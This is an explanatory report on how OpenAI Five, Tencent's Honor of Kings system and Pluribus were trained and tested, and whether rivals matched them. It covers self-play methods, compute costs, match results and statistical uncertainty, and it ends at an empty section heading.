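Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the team's average reward and τ is the team spirit. If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, the average is 2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 points and the others 0.6 each. With τ at 1, all five receive 2. OpenAI started with a low τ so that heroes first learned to fight, and raised it to 1 over the course of training.

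The smaller rewards greatly reduced the training needed, but the system could learn without them. In a small test, Berner and colleagues rewarded only wins and losses, and the system reached 155 on the TrueSkill rating scale. They set random play at 0 on this scale, and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games. A bot with hand-written rules, which can beat beginners but not experienced amateurs, rates about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions rated 254.

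### Changing the network during training

Valve updates Dota 2 about every two weeks, and OpenAI kept adding items, heroes and inputs to its system. Restarting training after each change would have been too slow, so the researchers developed a method called surgery to transfer a trained network into a new design.

The simplest case was adding a new input, such as the time until a group of creeps appears. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, where x is the list of inputs and W is a table of weights. The researchers added a column of zeros to W, so the larger network played exactly as before. Training could then move the new weights away from zero if the input was useful.

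Doubling the size of the LSTM was harder. If the new weights had started at zero, the new units would have stayed identical throughout training, but large random values would have made the network play worse. The researchers used the largest random values that did not noticeably weaken the network.

Adding new actions caused another problem. When OpenAI first let the network decide when to use buyback, which returns a dead hero to the game for gold, the network used it badly, then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone used buyback badly. After that, OpenAI introduced such changes in a small share of training games and slowly raised the share to 100%. Over ten months, the researchers performed more than twenty successful surgeries and many unsuccessful ones.

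### From The International to the world champions

OpenAI Five's opponents and rules changed a great deal in less than a year. In June 2018 both teams had to play the same five heroes, as The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* reported. The main matches after that were these:

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Draft in two games, audience chose OpenAI Five's heroes in the third |
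| August 2018, in private | Team Secret | 1–2 | Draft |
| August 2018, The International | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | Heroes chosen by a third party |
| October 2018, in private | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Two games with set heroes, one draft |
| January 2019, in private | SG Esports | 4–0 | Set heroes, draft, and two games with the same heroes on both sides |
| February 2019, in private | Alliance | 3–0 | Draft |
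| April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Draft |

In 2018, OpenAI Five lost both its exhibition games at The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reports that both human teams spent part of the matches trapping the bots in situations they could not escape.

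OpenAI had also just changed an important rule. In the earlier matches, each hero had its own courier, which could not die and constantly brought healing items, so OpenAI Five could keep attacking. At The International, each team had one courier that opponents could kill, as in normal play, and the system had trained with this rule for only six days. OpenAI did not think the change caused the losses. The games against Team Secret two weeks earlier support that view, because OpenAI Five lost two of the three under the old rule.

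OpenAI then kept training the same network until it had used eight times as much compute. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the one that had played at The International. OpenAI Five lost none of the major matches listed after The International, winning twelve in a row against four professional teams.

Without the other ten games, the 2–0 win over OG would be weak evidence, because a team would beat an equally strong opponent 2–0 a quarter of the time. OG were also the reigning champions but not the strongest team at the time, and GosuGamers ranked them eleventh in the world. After the match, OG player Johan "N0tail" Sundstein told the commentator Purge that his team would start to win very reliably if it could play the system 50 times.

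### Four days against the public

OpenAI had good reason to worry about repeated play. At The International in 2017, visitors played more than 1,000 games against its one-on-one bot and found three kinds of trick that beat it, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017). One was to lure the creeps into chasing the player around the map until the bot's tower fell to attrition. The same bot had been beating top professionals in ordinary play.

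To find out whether OpenAI Five had similar weaknesses, OpenAI let anyone play it over the internet from 18 to 21 April 2019. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It won 99.4% of them, counting as wins the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some for technical or personal reasons. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

Only 29 teams won, but they won 42 games in total, so at least one team won more than once. Someone may have found a repeatable trick, or a few teams may just have been very good. Four days was a short time to look for weaknesses, and OpenAI retired the system from competition after the OG match, so professionals never got the 50 games that Sundstein wanted.

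### Is a game with 17 heroes still Dota 2?

OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that its limited set of heroes made the game "very different" from Dota at the highest level. The set had only five heroes at the time, but the later 17 were still a small part of the game's 117. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible pairs of opposing teams, and with all 117 there are about 22 quadrillion, more than four billion times as many.

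The small pool also gave OpenAI Five an advantage in the draft. The network estimated its chance of winning, and OpenAI calculated this for every possible line-up in advance. A program then chose heroes on the assumption that the opponent would reply as well as possible. OG's players had spent their careers drafting from the full list. In the first game against them, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice and rose again after their second and third. These are OpenAI Five's own predictions and may be wrong, but the August 2018 matches showed that drafts can matter a lot. When the audience chose a deliberately bad team for OpenAI Five, it predicted a 2.9% chance of winning and lost (OpenAI, 2018).

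OpenAI also left out some items because they let a player control several units at once. By 2019, however, it had restored most of the other parts of the professional game that were missing in June 2018. The system's average reaction time also rose from 80 milliseconds in June 2018 to 217 in the final version, close to the 250 or so that people typically need.

Whether OpenAI Five could have learned the other 100 heroes is uncertain. Berner and colleagues trained small versions with different numbers of heroes and found that a pool of 80 slowed early training by only about 20%. They suggested that a full-scale run might need only about 20% more time. But OpenAI had already trained the main system with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, and its play with the new ones had reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was not improving fast enough to be ready for the match against OG.

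Differences between the experiments may help explain why the two results diverge. Every hero in the small tests started from scratch, whereas new heroes in the main system had to catch up with opponents who had already mastered theirs, which OpenAI offered as one explanation. The small tests also covered only early training, and Berner and colleagues warn that the slowdown could get worse later.

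OpenAI Five beat professionals at a limited version of Dota 2, and nobody has shown that it could play the full game at that level. A rival would need only the same 17 heroes to match the result under comparable rules, so the result is easier to match than the phrase "beat the world champions" suggests.

### Rerun, OpenAI's second attempt

Rerun, the agent that won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, started from random weights. OpenAI trained it from 18 May to 12 July 2019 to find out how much time surgery had saved, using the final version of the game, network and code throughout. The researchers used 512 GPUs to calculate updates (a third of OpenAI Five's peak), another 512 to run the network during games, and 51,200 CPUs to run the games themselves. They changed only four training settings during the run, including team spirit.

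Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, and its rating was still rising when the researchers stopped training it. They had planned further changes to the settings but had already shown what they wanted to.

By a rough calculation, surgery was still worthwhile, because restarting after each of the twenty major changes, at two months a time, would have taken 40 months instead of ten. But the original network levelled off at a lower strength than the one trained from scratch.

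Rerun's play got worse when its heroes began to use Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. Play improved again in a run without the item. OpenAI Five had not had this problem. Berner and colleagues suspect that this was because they had added the item late, after team spirit had reached 1, and that in Rerun the item made rewards too unpredictable. Their final code and settings were therefore not enough to repeat the training exactly, because the order in which the first network had learned things also mattered.

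Rerun's 98% win rate was against OpenAI Five, and the list of major matches includes no games between Rerun and people. A program can beat one opponent almost every time without being better against everyone, just as rock beats scissors but loses to paper. This is unlikely to explain the whole 98%, because Rerun learned from self-play and not by training against OpenAI Five, but the win rate doesn't measure how much stronger Rerun would have been against OG.

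### What a second attempt costs

Rerun shows that a second attempt can take much less compute than the first. But the 150 petaflop/s-days cover only the GPUs that calculated updates, which Berner and colleagues put at about 30% of the cost. Another 30% went on GPUs that ran the network during games, 30% on CPUs and 10% on everything else.

Rerun used 1,024 GPUs for 55 days, or about 1.35 million GPU-hours. If GPUs also made up 60% of its cost, the total would be about $2.25 million for every dollar that a GPU costs per hour. Repeating OpenAI Five would then cost millions of dollars, roughly as much as the estimate for one AlphaStar training run.

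Training on fewer machines would take longer but use less compute in total. Berner and colleagues found that a system with an eighth of Rerun's machines took about two and a half times as long to reach a given level early in training. At that rate it would need about five months instead of Rerun's two, and less than a third of the compute. They expected the real delay to be longer, because the speed advantage of larger systems seemed to grow as play improved.

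Rerun is much weaker evidence of how hard the task would be for outsiders. The seven people who ran it had all helped build OpenAI Five, and they had its finished code. Berner and colleagues write that they could not have taken an approach like Rerun's from the start, because they learned the lessons behind that code during the first run.

Some of those lessons are easy to miss. In early versions, OpenAI played each game to the end before learning from it, so the data was sometimes hours old and the updates were useless or harmful. Later tests showed that a delay of only a few minutes slowed training significantly, and that learning from the same data two or three times could halve its speed. Bugs were also hard to notice. The version that beat amateur teams in June 2018 still had several, including one that heavily punished heroes for reaching level 25.

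OpenAI then published many of these lessons, along with the rewards and settings for Rerun. A team that started after 2019 would therefore have had an easier task than the original team, but a harder one than the Rerun researchers, because it would still have had to write its own training system and work out what the paper left out. Three companies rebuilt AlphaStar's method, which suggests that a capable team can do this, though each attempted only one race pairing.

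### Attempts at Dota 2 itself

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the main paper on Tencent's Honor of Kings system, calls OpenAI Five the state of the art for five-against-five MOBA games and compares its own results with no other Dota 2 system. The paper discusses only representative work, so it could easily have left out a hobby project, and it can't cover later work.

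OpenAI's progress suggests how far a smaller project could get. Its June 2018 version used 11 petaflop/s-days of compute and won two of its first three games against each of two teams, one amateur and one semi-professional. The August version used 35 and beat former professionals. Both played under easier rules than those of the OG match. The version that lost at The International had used about 100, judging by OpenAI's statement that the final version used eight times as much. A university group with a twentieth of OpenAI Five's compute and similar know-how could therefore hope for a strong amateur team, and perhaps more, but could not expect to beat the best professionals. A hobbyist who writes rules by hand would do worse, since OpenAI's scripted bot could beat only beginners.

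An outsider would also need fast access to the game. Valve offers an interface for bots, but OpenAI found it slow at collecting information and replaced it with a faster method that Valve helped to add. OpenAI had also modified the game to run on cloud computers without displays. Public records of games were easier to get. OpenAI had collected 5.8 million by August 2017, though OpenAI Five did not learn from them.

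### Tencent's Honor of Kings system

Tencent publishes Honor of Kings, in which, like Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers and home base. Tencent's researchers began with one hero on each side, as OpenAI had done. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that beat top professionals at full one-on-one games.

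The five-player system that followed had a pool of 40 heroes out of the game's 101. When Tencent's researchers trained with random teams from this pool, as OpenAI had done with its 17 heroes, the system was still about 400 Elo points below their target after 480 hours. They concluded that random teams present too many unfamiliar combinations at once, and divided the training into three phases:

- They split the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate small network, called a teacher, on one fixed match-up from each group.
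- They trained a single larger network, the student, to copy the teachers' choices and their estimates of who was winning.
- They continued to train the student by self-play, now with random teams from all 40 heroes.

The whole process took two weeks (336 hours) on 320 GPUs and 35,000 ordinary processors. This is about a thirteenth of Rerun's GPU-hours and a sixth of its processor-hours, though the machines may have differed. The comparison also leaves out failed experiments, and Tencent could run six or seven experiments of this size at once.

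Tencent's researchers also adapted PPO. The standard version limits how strongly training reinforces an action that went well, but not how strongly it penalizes one that went badly and has since become much more likely. If the old network chose such an action 1% of the time and the new one chooses it 20% of the time, that example counts 20 times as much. Tencent capped the factor at 3. During training, the part of the network that estimates who is winning also received information hidden from the players, as in AlphaStar. Berner and colleagues had suggested trying this in Dota 2.

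OpenAI's method of calculating every line-up in advance did not work with 40 heroes. Tencent replaced it with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines promising choices in more depth than others. Teams drafted this way won 68% of games against teams of the heroes with the highest individual win rates.

The tests were larger than any that OpenAI or DeepMind had run. From February to April 2020, professional teams played the system every week, and Tencent encouraged them to use their best heroes and try different strategies. The system won 40 of 42 matches. In the first five days of May, Tencent opened it to the public, but only to top-ranked players, who could play as often as they liked and received a title and rewards if they won. The system won 97.7% of 642,047 matches.

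The conditions look reasonably fair. The system took 193 milliseconds to react and averaged 80.5 actions per minute, compared with 80.3 for top players. The professionals also had ten weeks to learn its habits, a kind of test that OpenAI Five never had. However, we can't tell from the overall win rate whether a few players learned to beat it regularly, which is possible because humans won more than 14,000 games in the public test.

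### Does the same strength in a similar game count?

Tencent's result should count if the question is whether anyone else could do what OpenAI did. The two games are alike enough that Tencent started from OpenAI's training method and found the same problem when it added heroes. It then used more than twice as many heroes as OpenAI and played more games against professionals. Its researchers believe their methods would work in other MOBA games because the rules are similar. Also, if only Dota 2 counted, a rival would have to work with a game that Valve changes every two weeks to match OpenAI Five.

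But despite the resemblance, the difficulty could differ greatly. Tencent's final network had 17 million weights, about a ninth of OpenAI Five's. This may reflect better design or an easier game, and the published results are not enough to tell which. The strength of the opponents is also hard to compare, because a professional's skill in one game doesn't measure the standard of play in the other, and the two systems cannot play each other.

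Tencent also had advantages as the game's publisher. It could read the information it needed from the game engine, choose balanced groups of heroes from its records of human games, and run all its experiments on one series of game versions. OpenAI had Valve's help, but it had to adapt to new versions during training. Tencent's success in its own game therefore doesn't show that it could do as well in another company's game.

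Accepting similar games would also make the standard hard to apply. If Honor of Kings counts as a match for Dota 2, so would League of Legends, the game in xAI's challenge, and it is unclear where the list would end. By the strict definition, Tencent did not match OpenAI Five, because its AI never played Dota 2.

Still, by the spring of 2020, about a year after the OG match, a team outside OpenAI had learned the method, solved a problem that OpenAI had left open and beaten professionals at Honor of Kings, another five-player MOBA game. So if nobody matched OpenAI Five in Dota 2, the lack of some secret technique is unlikely to be the reason, although the Honor of Kings result doesn't show how much harder Dota 2 would have been.

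## How did Pluribus beat poker professionals, and has anyone equalled it?

Pluribus worked out a rough strategy by playing against itself for eight days, then improved on it during each hand. It won money from professionals in two experiments, but its lead over one of the best players was too small to rule out luck. Almost all the strong poker programs published since then play against a single opponent, so they don't match Pluribus, which plays against several. Someone may have matched it without publishing the result.

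### The rules

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer adds five shared cards in stages. The players bet before any shared cards appear, then again after the third, fourth and fifth. On each turn, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet) or raise the bet. In the no-limit version, a raise can be as large as the player's remaining chips. The last player who hasn't folded wins the pot, or if several players remain at the end, the one with the best five-card hand wins it.

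Two players have to bet before play begins. In the Pluribus experiments, these forced bets were $50 (the small blind) and $100 (the big blind), and everyone started every hand with $10,000 in chips. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb, so a player who wins 10 mbb earns an average of $1 per hand at these stakes.

### Learning from regret

Pluribus trained with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that every competitive Texas hold'em program from at least the previous six years had used some form of it. After each simulated hand, the program reviews its decisions and calculates how much more or less each other action would have earned. It can do this because its opponents are copies of itself, so it knows how they would have responded. It adds these differences to a running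 total for each action, called the action's regret. A high regret means the program would have done better by choosing the action more often.

A rule known as regret matching turns the regrets into probabilities:

p(a) = R⁺(a) / ΣR⁺

Here R⁺(a) is the regret of action a, or zero if the regret is negative, and ΣR⁺ is the sum of R⁺ over all actions. If no action has a positive regret, the program gives every action the same probability. Regrets start at zero, so at first it plays at random.

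Suppose the program is facing a bet, and its regrets so far are −40 for folding, 30 for calling and 90 for raising. The positive regrets add up to 120, so it calls 30/120 = 25% of the time and raises 90/120 = 75% of the time. In the next simulated hand, folding would earn 0, calling 80 and raising −40. The program's current mix would earn 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × (−40) = −10 on average, and it adds each action's difference from −10 to that action's regret:

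| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret so far | −40 | 30 | 90 |
| Probability | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Earnings in this hand | 0 | 80 | −40 |
| Difference from −10 | +10 | +90 | −30 |
| New regret | −30 | 120 | 60 |
| New probability | 0% | 67% | 33% |

The program now calls twice as often as it raises. It still never folds, but the regret for folding has gone up, and if more hands turn out like this, it will start to fold sometimes.

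Pluribus used a version of CFR that samples hands at random, because going through every possible hand would take far too long. It also gave less weight to its early, mostly random play. In the original form of CFR, the first round of training has a weight of 1/T after T rounds, or 1% after 100 rounds. Pluribus's version reduces this to 2/(T(T + 1)), or about 0.02% after 100 rounds. Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimated in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that this weighting made training about three times as fast. They suspected that a second change, which skipped very bad actions in 95% of rounds, doubled the speed again.

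### A blueprint for a smaller game

No-limit hold'em is too large for this method to cover in full. Facebook AI (2019) said in its announcement of Pluribus that storing a regret for every action at every decision would take more bytes than there are atoms in the universe. Brown and Sandholm therefore trained Pluribus on a version of the game that they had simplified in two ways.

First, the researchers limited the bet sizes. A player can normally raise by any whole-dollar amount, but a $200 bet differs little from a $201 bet. Pluribus considered between one and 14 sizes, depending on the situation. The researchers picked these by hand from those that earlier versions had often used.

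Second, they grouped similar hands. There are 1,286,792 strategically different combinations of private and shared cards after the first three shared cards, and about 2.4 billion after the fifth. For each round after the first, Pluribus sorted the combinations into 200 groups and played every hand in a group the same way. For example, a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight might share a group. The groups average about 6,400 combinations in the second round and about 12 million in the last, so some will contain hands that a good player would treat differently.

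The result was the blueprint, a strategy for the whole simplified game. Pluribus relied on it mainly in the first betting round, where it did not need to group hands.

### Looking a few moves ahead

From the second round on, Pluribus calculated a new strategy for the situation at the table. It treated every hand in the current round separately and grouped only the hands of later rounds. If an opponent bet an amount that wasn't on Pluribus's list of bet sizes, the program added the amount and recalculated.

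A chess program looks a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning. This doesn't work in poker because, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, opponents can change their response. Libratus, the two-player program that Brown and Sandholm had built before Pluribus, avoided the problem by always calculating to the end of the hand. That would take too much computing power with six players.

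Pluribus instead stopped looking ahead after a few moves and let each remaining player choose one of four strategies for the rest of the hand. One was the blueprint, and the other three were versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. To make the version that folded more, Pluribus multiplied the blueprint's probability of folding by five, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, if the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the weights become 100, 60 and 20. The new strategy folds 56% of the time, calls 33% and raises 11%.

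These choices penalise predictable plans. If Pluribus bets only when it has a very strong hand, the simulated opponents can switch to the strategy that folds more, so the strong hands win very little. The search finds that Pluribus earns more by sometimes bluffing. Four strategies cover only a small part of what a real opponent might do, but they are enough to penalise the most lopsided plans.

Pluribus could also choose among the four strategies for its own future play. In an earlier two-player version, only the opponent had this choice, and the program played too cautiously. Brown and Sandholm call the limited search the most important improvement that made six-player poker possible, and estimate that it cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

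Pluribus also had to avoid giving away its cards. Before acting, it worked out what it would do with every hand it could have, then took the action for its actual hand. It kept a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands a player might hold, and updated these after each round. If its strategy always raises with one hand and raises with another only a tenth of the time, a raise makes the first hand ten times as likely, relative to the second, as it was before.

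Pluribus made this calculation for its opponents as if they played the way it would, so someone who bluffed much more often could mislead it. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that the approach isn't guaranteed to work even with two players, but they found that it usually played better than safer alternatives and was about four times as fast. To reduce the risk, they started each search from the beginning of the current betting round, which allowed for opponents having changed strategy during that round.

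### Why the guarantees stop at two players

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows a Nash equilibrium cannot lose on average, apart from any advantage that the rules give one side. In these games, CFR's average strategy approaches an equilibrium, so a program that trains long enough becomes very hard to beat.

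This does not hold with more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose places on a ring and want to be as far as possible from each other. With three players and 12 places numbered like a clock, stands at 12, 4 and 8 are in equilibrium, and so are stands at 1, 5 and 9 or at 2, 6 and 10. If one player picks 12 from the first arrangement, another picks 5 from the second and the third picks 10 from the last, the players at 10 and 12 are only two places apart. The three choices together are not an equilibrium, even though each player followed an equilibrium strategy.

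An equilibrium is also hard to compute. Researchers know of no fast method for two-player games in which gains and losses don't cancel out. Adding a third player who makes no decisions and gains or loses the difference turns any such game into a three-player game in which they do cancel out. A fast method for three-player games of this kind would therefore solve the two-player games too.

In six-player poker, CFR still guarantees that, over a long training run, its average performance catches up with that of the best single strategy it could have stuck with. But this guarantee covers only the opponents it met in training, so it is a poor guide to how the program will do against people. Brown and Sandholm therefore dropped the goal of finding an equilibrium and aimed for a program that beats professionals in practice, which they could show only by testing it against professionals.

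### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. On each of 12 days, Brown and Sandholm chose the five from whichever of 13 professionals were available. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the others could study their habits, and the professionals knew which player was Pluribus.

The researchers divided $50,000 among the professionals according to performance. Pay ranged from $0.40 to $1.60 per hand, and a player who broke even earned $1. This gave the professionals a reason to play well without risking their own money.

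In the second experiment, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not gang up on the person, because Pluribus did not know who its opponents were or adapt its strategy to them. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, both winners of major tournaments, each played 5,000 hands. Facebook AI added a third professional, Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the world's best player at this form of poker. He played after Brown and Sandholm had submitted the final paper.

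| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's lead (mbb per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Elias, against five copies | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Ferguson, against five copies | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Loeliger, against five copies | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

The standard error measures how much luck typically changes a result. With a standard error of 25, Pluribus would lead by 48 mbb per hand or more about 2.8% of the time if it were only as good as its opponents. Elias and Ferguson together lost 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15, and luck alone would produce a loss at least that large about 1.4% of the time.

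These results are good but not overwhelming. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which tested only whether Pluribus was better. The usual 95% range for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97 mbb, so it just includes zero. But the second experiment also favoured Pluribus, and it would be surprising if both results were luck.

Loeliger's result is much weaker evidence because his loss was half a standard error, so he could easily have been as good as Pluribus or slightly better. The published results therefore leave open whether Pluribus was superhuman, but they show that it was stronger than a typical group of elite professionals. A rival would need to show the same to match it.

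The first experiment also tested whether people could learn to beat Pluribus. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals found no weakness they could use. But some had much less time to look for one than others, as one professional played only 488 hands and another played 9,121.

### Taking out the luck

Even a much better player can lose money over 10,000 hands. Researchers reduce this problem with AIVAT, a method that estimates how lucky a player was and adjusts the winnings.

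Suppose Pluribus bets half the time and checks (declines to bet) the other half. AIVAT estimates that betting would earn $200 on average and checking $100, so the average over both is $150. AIVAT then subtracts $50 from Pluribus's result when it bets and adds $50 when it checks. These corrections cancel out over many hands even if the estimates are wrong, although bad estimates remove less of the luck. AIVAT also corrects for the cards, because the probability of each card is known.

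Brown and Sandholm found that the method cut the variance of the results by a factor of about nine, so the standard error in the first experiment was 25 mbb instead of about 75.

*Playing the Player* (2025), Paterson and Sanders's white paper about their own poker bot, objects that Pluribus lost money before the AIVAT adjustment. It argues that AIVAT only measures how closely Pluribus followed the strategy of a stronger version of itself. This is wrong, because AIVAT starts from the actual winnings and adds corrections that average out to zero. Even with a true advantage of 48 mbb, Pluribus would have lost money in about a quarter of such experiments if luck alone had a standard error of 75 mbb. The white paper also wrongly gives the length of the Libratus match as 10,000 hands, while Scientific American reports 120,000.

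Still, the adjustment does not remove all the luck. The professionals played 13 more hands than the planned 10,000, and Brown and Sandholm left these out. Including them would have raised Pluribus's average lead from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb. These extra hands probably explain why Facebook AI gives the probability of a lucky win as 2.1% and the paper gives 2.8%.

AIVAT can't remove much of the luck from the human players' results, because nobody knows the probabilities behind their decisions. After a simpler adjustment, six of the 13 professionals finished ahead and seven behind, but none of these results was more than two standard errors from zero. The experiment therefore can't show which professionals, if any, were better than Pluribus.

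### What the $144 covers

Pluribus's $144 training run used less than 512 gigabytes of memory and 12,400 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core). One AlphaStar training run would cost about $3.2 million. Even the two-player game took Libratus about 15 million core-hours to learn, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). That is more than a thousand times as many as Pluribus used.

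Pluribus also ran on modest hardware, using two ordinary processors with 28 cores in total and 128 gigabytes of memory. It took about 20 seconds per hand when it played copies of itself. Brown told Business Insider that similar software could probably run on an iPhone and play only slightly worse. *PokerGPT* (2024), which describes a language-model approach to poker with several players, says Pluribus needs a lot of computing power and memory, but that seems inconsistent with these figures.

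But the $144 covers only the final training run. Brown and Sandholm say most of the code came from Sandholm's laboratory, which had studied computer poker for more than 16 years. They also needed earlier versions of Pluribus to choose the bet sizes. In an NPR interview quoted by Quartz, Elias said he had watched the program go from mediocre to world-class in days or weeks. Quartz presents his games as part of how the researchers optimised Pluribus, but the paper says Pluribus's strategy came entirely from self-play. Elias may have played versions from different stages of training.

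Testing Pluribus cost far more than training it. The 13 professionals in the first experiment shared $50,000, Elias received $2,000 and Ferguson received $4,000. That total of $56,000, which excludes any payment to Loeliger, is nearly 400 times the cost of the training run. A rival trying to prove it had equalled Pluribus would face similar costs and would also have to find elite players willing to take part.

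### What Brown and Sandholm published and withheld

Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode, a step-by-step description of a program that a computer cannot run directly, for the whole training method and the order of steps in the search. They also gave many of the settings, such as the 200 groups of hands and the factor of five in the alternative strategies. In the pseudocode for live play, the search calculation appears only by name, and the text describes it in words. Rebuilding that part would take the most guesswork, since they call the search the most intricate component of the system.

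Pluribus's developers also released the hands from the experiments, so others could study how it played. *Rational AI* (2021), for example, compares Pluribus's decisions with those of its human opponents, though it notes that some of the players may be mislabelled. The hands help a rival check whether a rebuilt program plays like Pluribus, but they don't show its strategy for situations that never came up.

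Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because of poker's commercial side. Scientific American explained that releasing it would probably help superhuman programs spread and could badly disrupt online poker. Brown told Business Insider that the possible effect on the poker community was part of the reason.

Sandholm and Brown also had stakes in two companies that Sandholm had founded, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, which held exclusive licences to the earlier code that made up most of Pluribus. Strategic Machine applied the technology to poker, among other things. Neither researcher gave this commercial interest as a reason for withholding the code, and the licences would have made a full release difficult in any case.

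Pluribus's owners published its method but withheld the code, which mostly meant more work for a rival. According to the paper, Brown wrote the code himself, though he built on the laboratory's existing programs, so a rebuild would probably not need a large team. It would need people who understood CFR well, and by 2019 many people had published on it.

### Later systems for two players

The best-documented later system came from Facebook, with Brown as one of its lead researchers, a year after he had said that the team would stop working on poker. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes ReBeL, a program that learns two-player games with hidden information in much the same way as AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learned chess and Go.

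ReBeL's main idea is to turn poker into a game without hidden information. In this version, the players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn a player announces what they would do with every possible hand, for example "raise with aces, fold with a seven and a two", and the referee carries out the right action. Everybody hears the announcements and can calculate from them how likely each hand is. These probabilities describe the position completely, as the pieces on the board do in chess. ReBeL trains a neural network to estimate how good such a position is for each player, and uses the estimates when it looks ahead.

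ReBeL beat Dong Kim, who had also played against Pluribus, by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, with a standard error of 69. It also beat Slumbot, a former champion among poker programs, by 45 mbb, with a standard error of 5. ReBeL used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate training data, far more hardware than Pluribus used, even though its game had fewer players. But it relied on much less knowledge of poker.

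ReBeL doesn't match Pluribus because it plays against only one opponent, and Brown and colleagues prove their guarantees only for two players. Brown also helped build Pluribus, so even a six-player version of ReBeL would not have come entirely from rivals. The team released its code for a dice game but withheld the poker code.

According to Brown and colleagues, existing programs were generally trained for a fixed number of chips or certain bet sizes, and retraining them for other cases took too much computing to do during a game. Pluribus, for example, started every hand with 100 big blinds, while players at a real table win and lose chips from hand to hand. ReBeL could adjust to any number of chips within seconds, which would make it more useful for cheating than earlier programs.

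Other groups worked on two-player poker. *Student of Games* (2021), by researchers at the Prague company EquiLibre Technologies and DeepMind, presents a single method for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. It beat the strongest openly available program at two-player no-limit hold'em. *DecisionHoldem* (2022) describes another two-player program, which also searches a limited number of moves ahead. The paper says that many new algorithms had been tested only on tiny versions of poker and might not work well in Texas hold'em.

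*A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) observes that poker programs deal almost exclusively with two-player games, and points to the difficulty of computing an equilibrium for more than two players. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Pluribus succeeded without computing an equilibrium. Two-player programs are also easier to test. ReBeL's developers could test it against Slumbot and other programs, but a new six-player program cannot be tested against Pluribus, because outsiders don't have it. *SpinGPT* (2025), which applies language models to poker, still names Pluribus as the first AI to surpass human experts at poker with more than two players.

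### Rebuilds and solvers

Some programmers have tried to rebuild Pluribus from its description. Agnar22's plan for the open-source project *Pluribus* starts with Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, for two and then three players, and moves on to live search and two-player no-limit hold'em before the full game. The task list includes building and training the program but no matches against strong players. Without such matches, a rebuild can at most reproduce the method.

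Professionals also use commercial programs called solvers, which calculate a balanced strategy for a particular situation. According to a commenter on *Let's Read*, a forum post about the Pluribus paper, users at the time had to tell the solver which hands each player was likely to have and which two or three bet sizes to consider, because it couldn't handle more. The quality of the answer therefore depended on how accurately the user had guessed about the other players.

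A solver of this kind doesn't match Pluribus, because a person does part of the work. Pluribus had to estimate its opponents' likely hands itself, starting from the first bet. Solvers may have improved since 2019, but they can be useful without playing at a table. Their makers can sell them to players who want to study, so a test like Pluribus's would be an unusual expense.

### Bots that play for money

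*Playing the Player* describes Patrick, a bot that Paterson and Sanders ran online for real money from 1 January to 26 February 2023, at tables with blinds of one and two cents. Patrick played 64,267 hands against 7,159 people. Unlike Pluribus, it tried to exploit its opponents' particular mistakes.

Patrick won 138 mbb per hand before the rake, the site's fee. The rake took 108 of this, and a small refund from the site left Patrick with 37, or about $48 over eight weeks at two cents per big blind. Luck could explain much of this profit. If Patrick's results varied as much from hand to hand as those of Pluribus did before the AIVAT adjustment, the standard error would be about 30 mbb. Patrick's opponents were also playing for pennies, so even a certain profit would not show that Patrick plays as well as Pluribus.

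Patrick is better evidence of how easily a bot can play unnoticed. It read the game from the screen, so it did not need the site's cooperation, whereas the Dota 2 and StarCraft II systems depended on the games' publishers. Paterson and Sanders list five breakdowns, and attribute four to outside causes such as power and network failures and the fifth to a change in the site's screen layout. They published their account in November 2025, more than two and a half years after the trial, and nobody outside the project needed to know about the trial until then.

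### Why a match might stay unannounced

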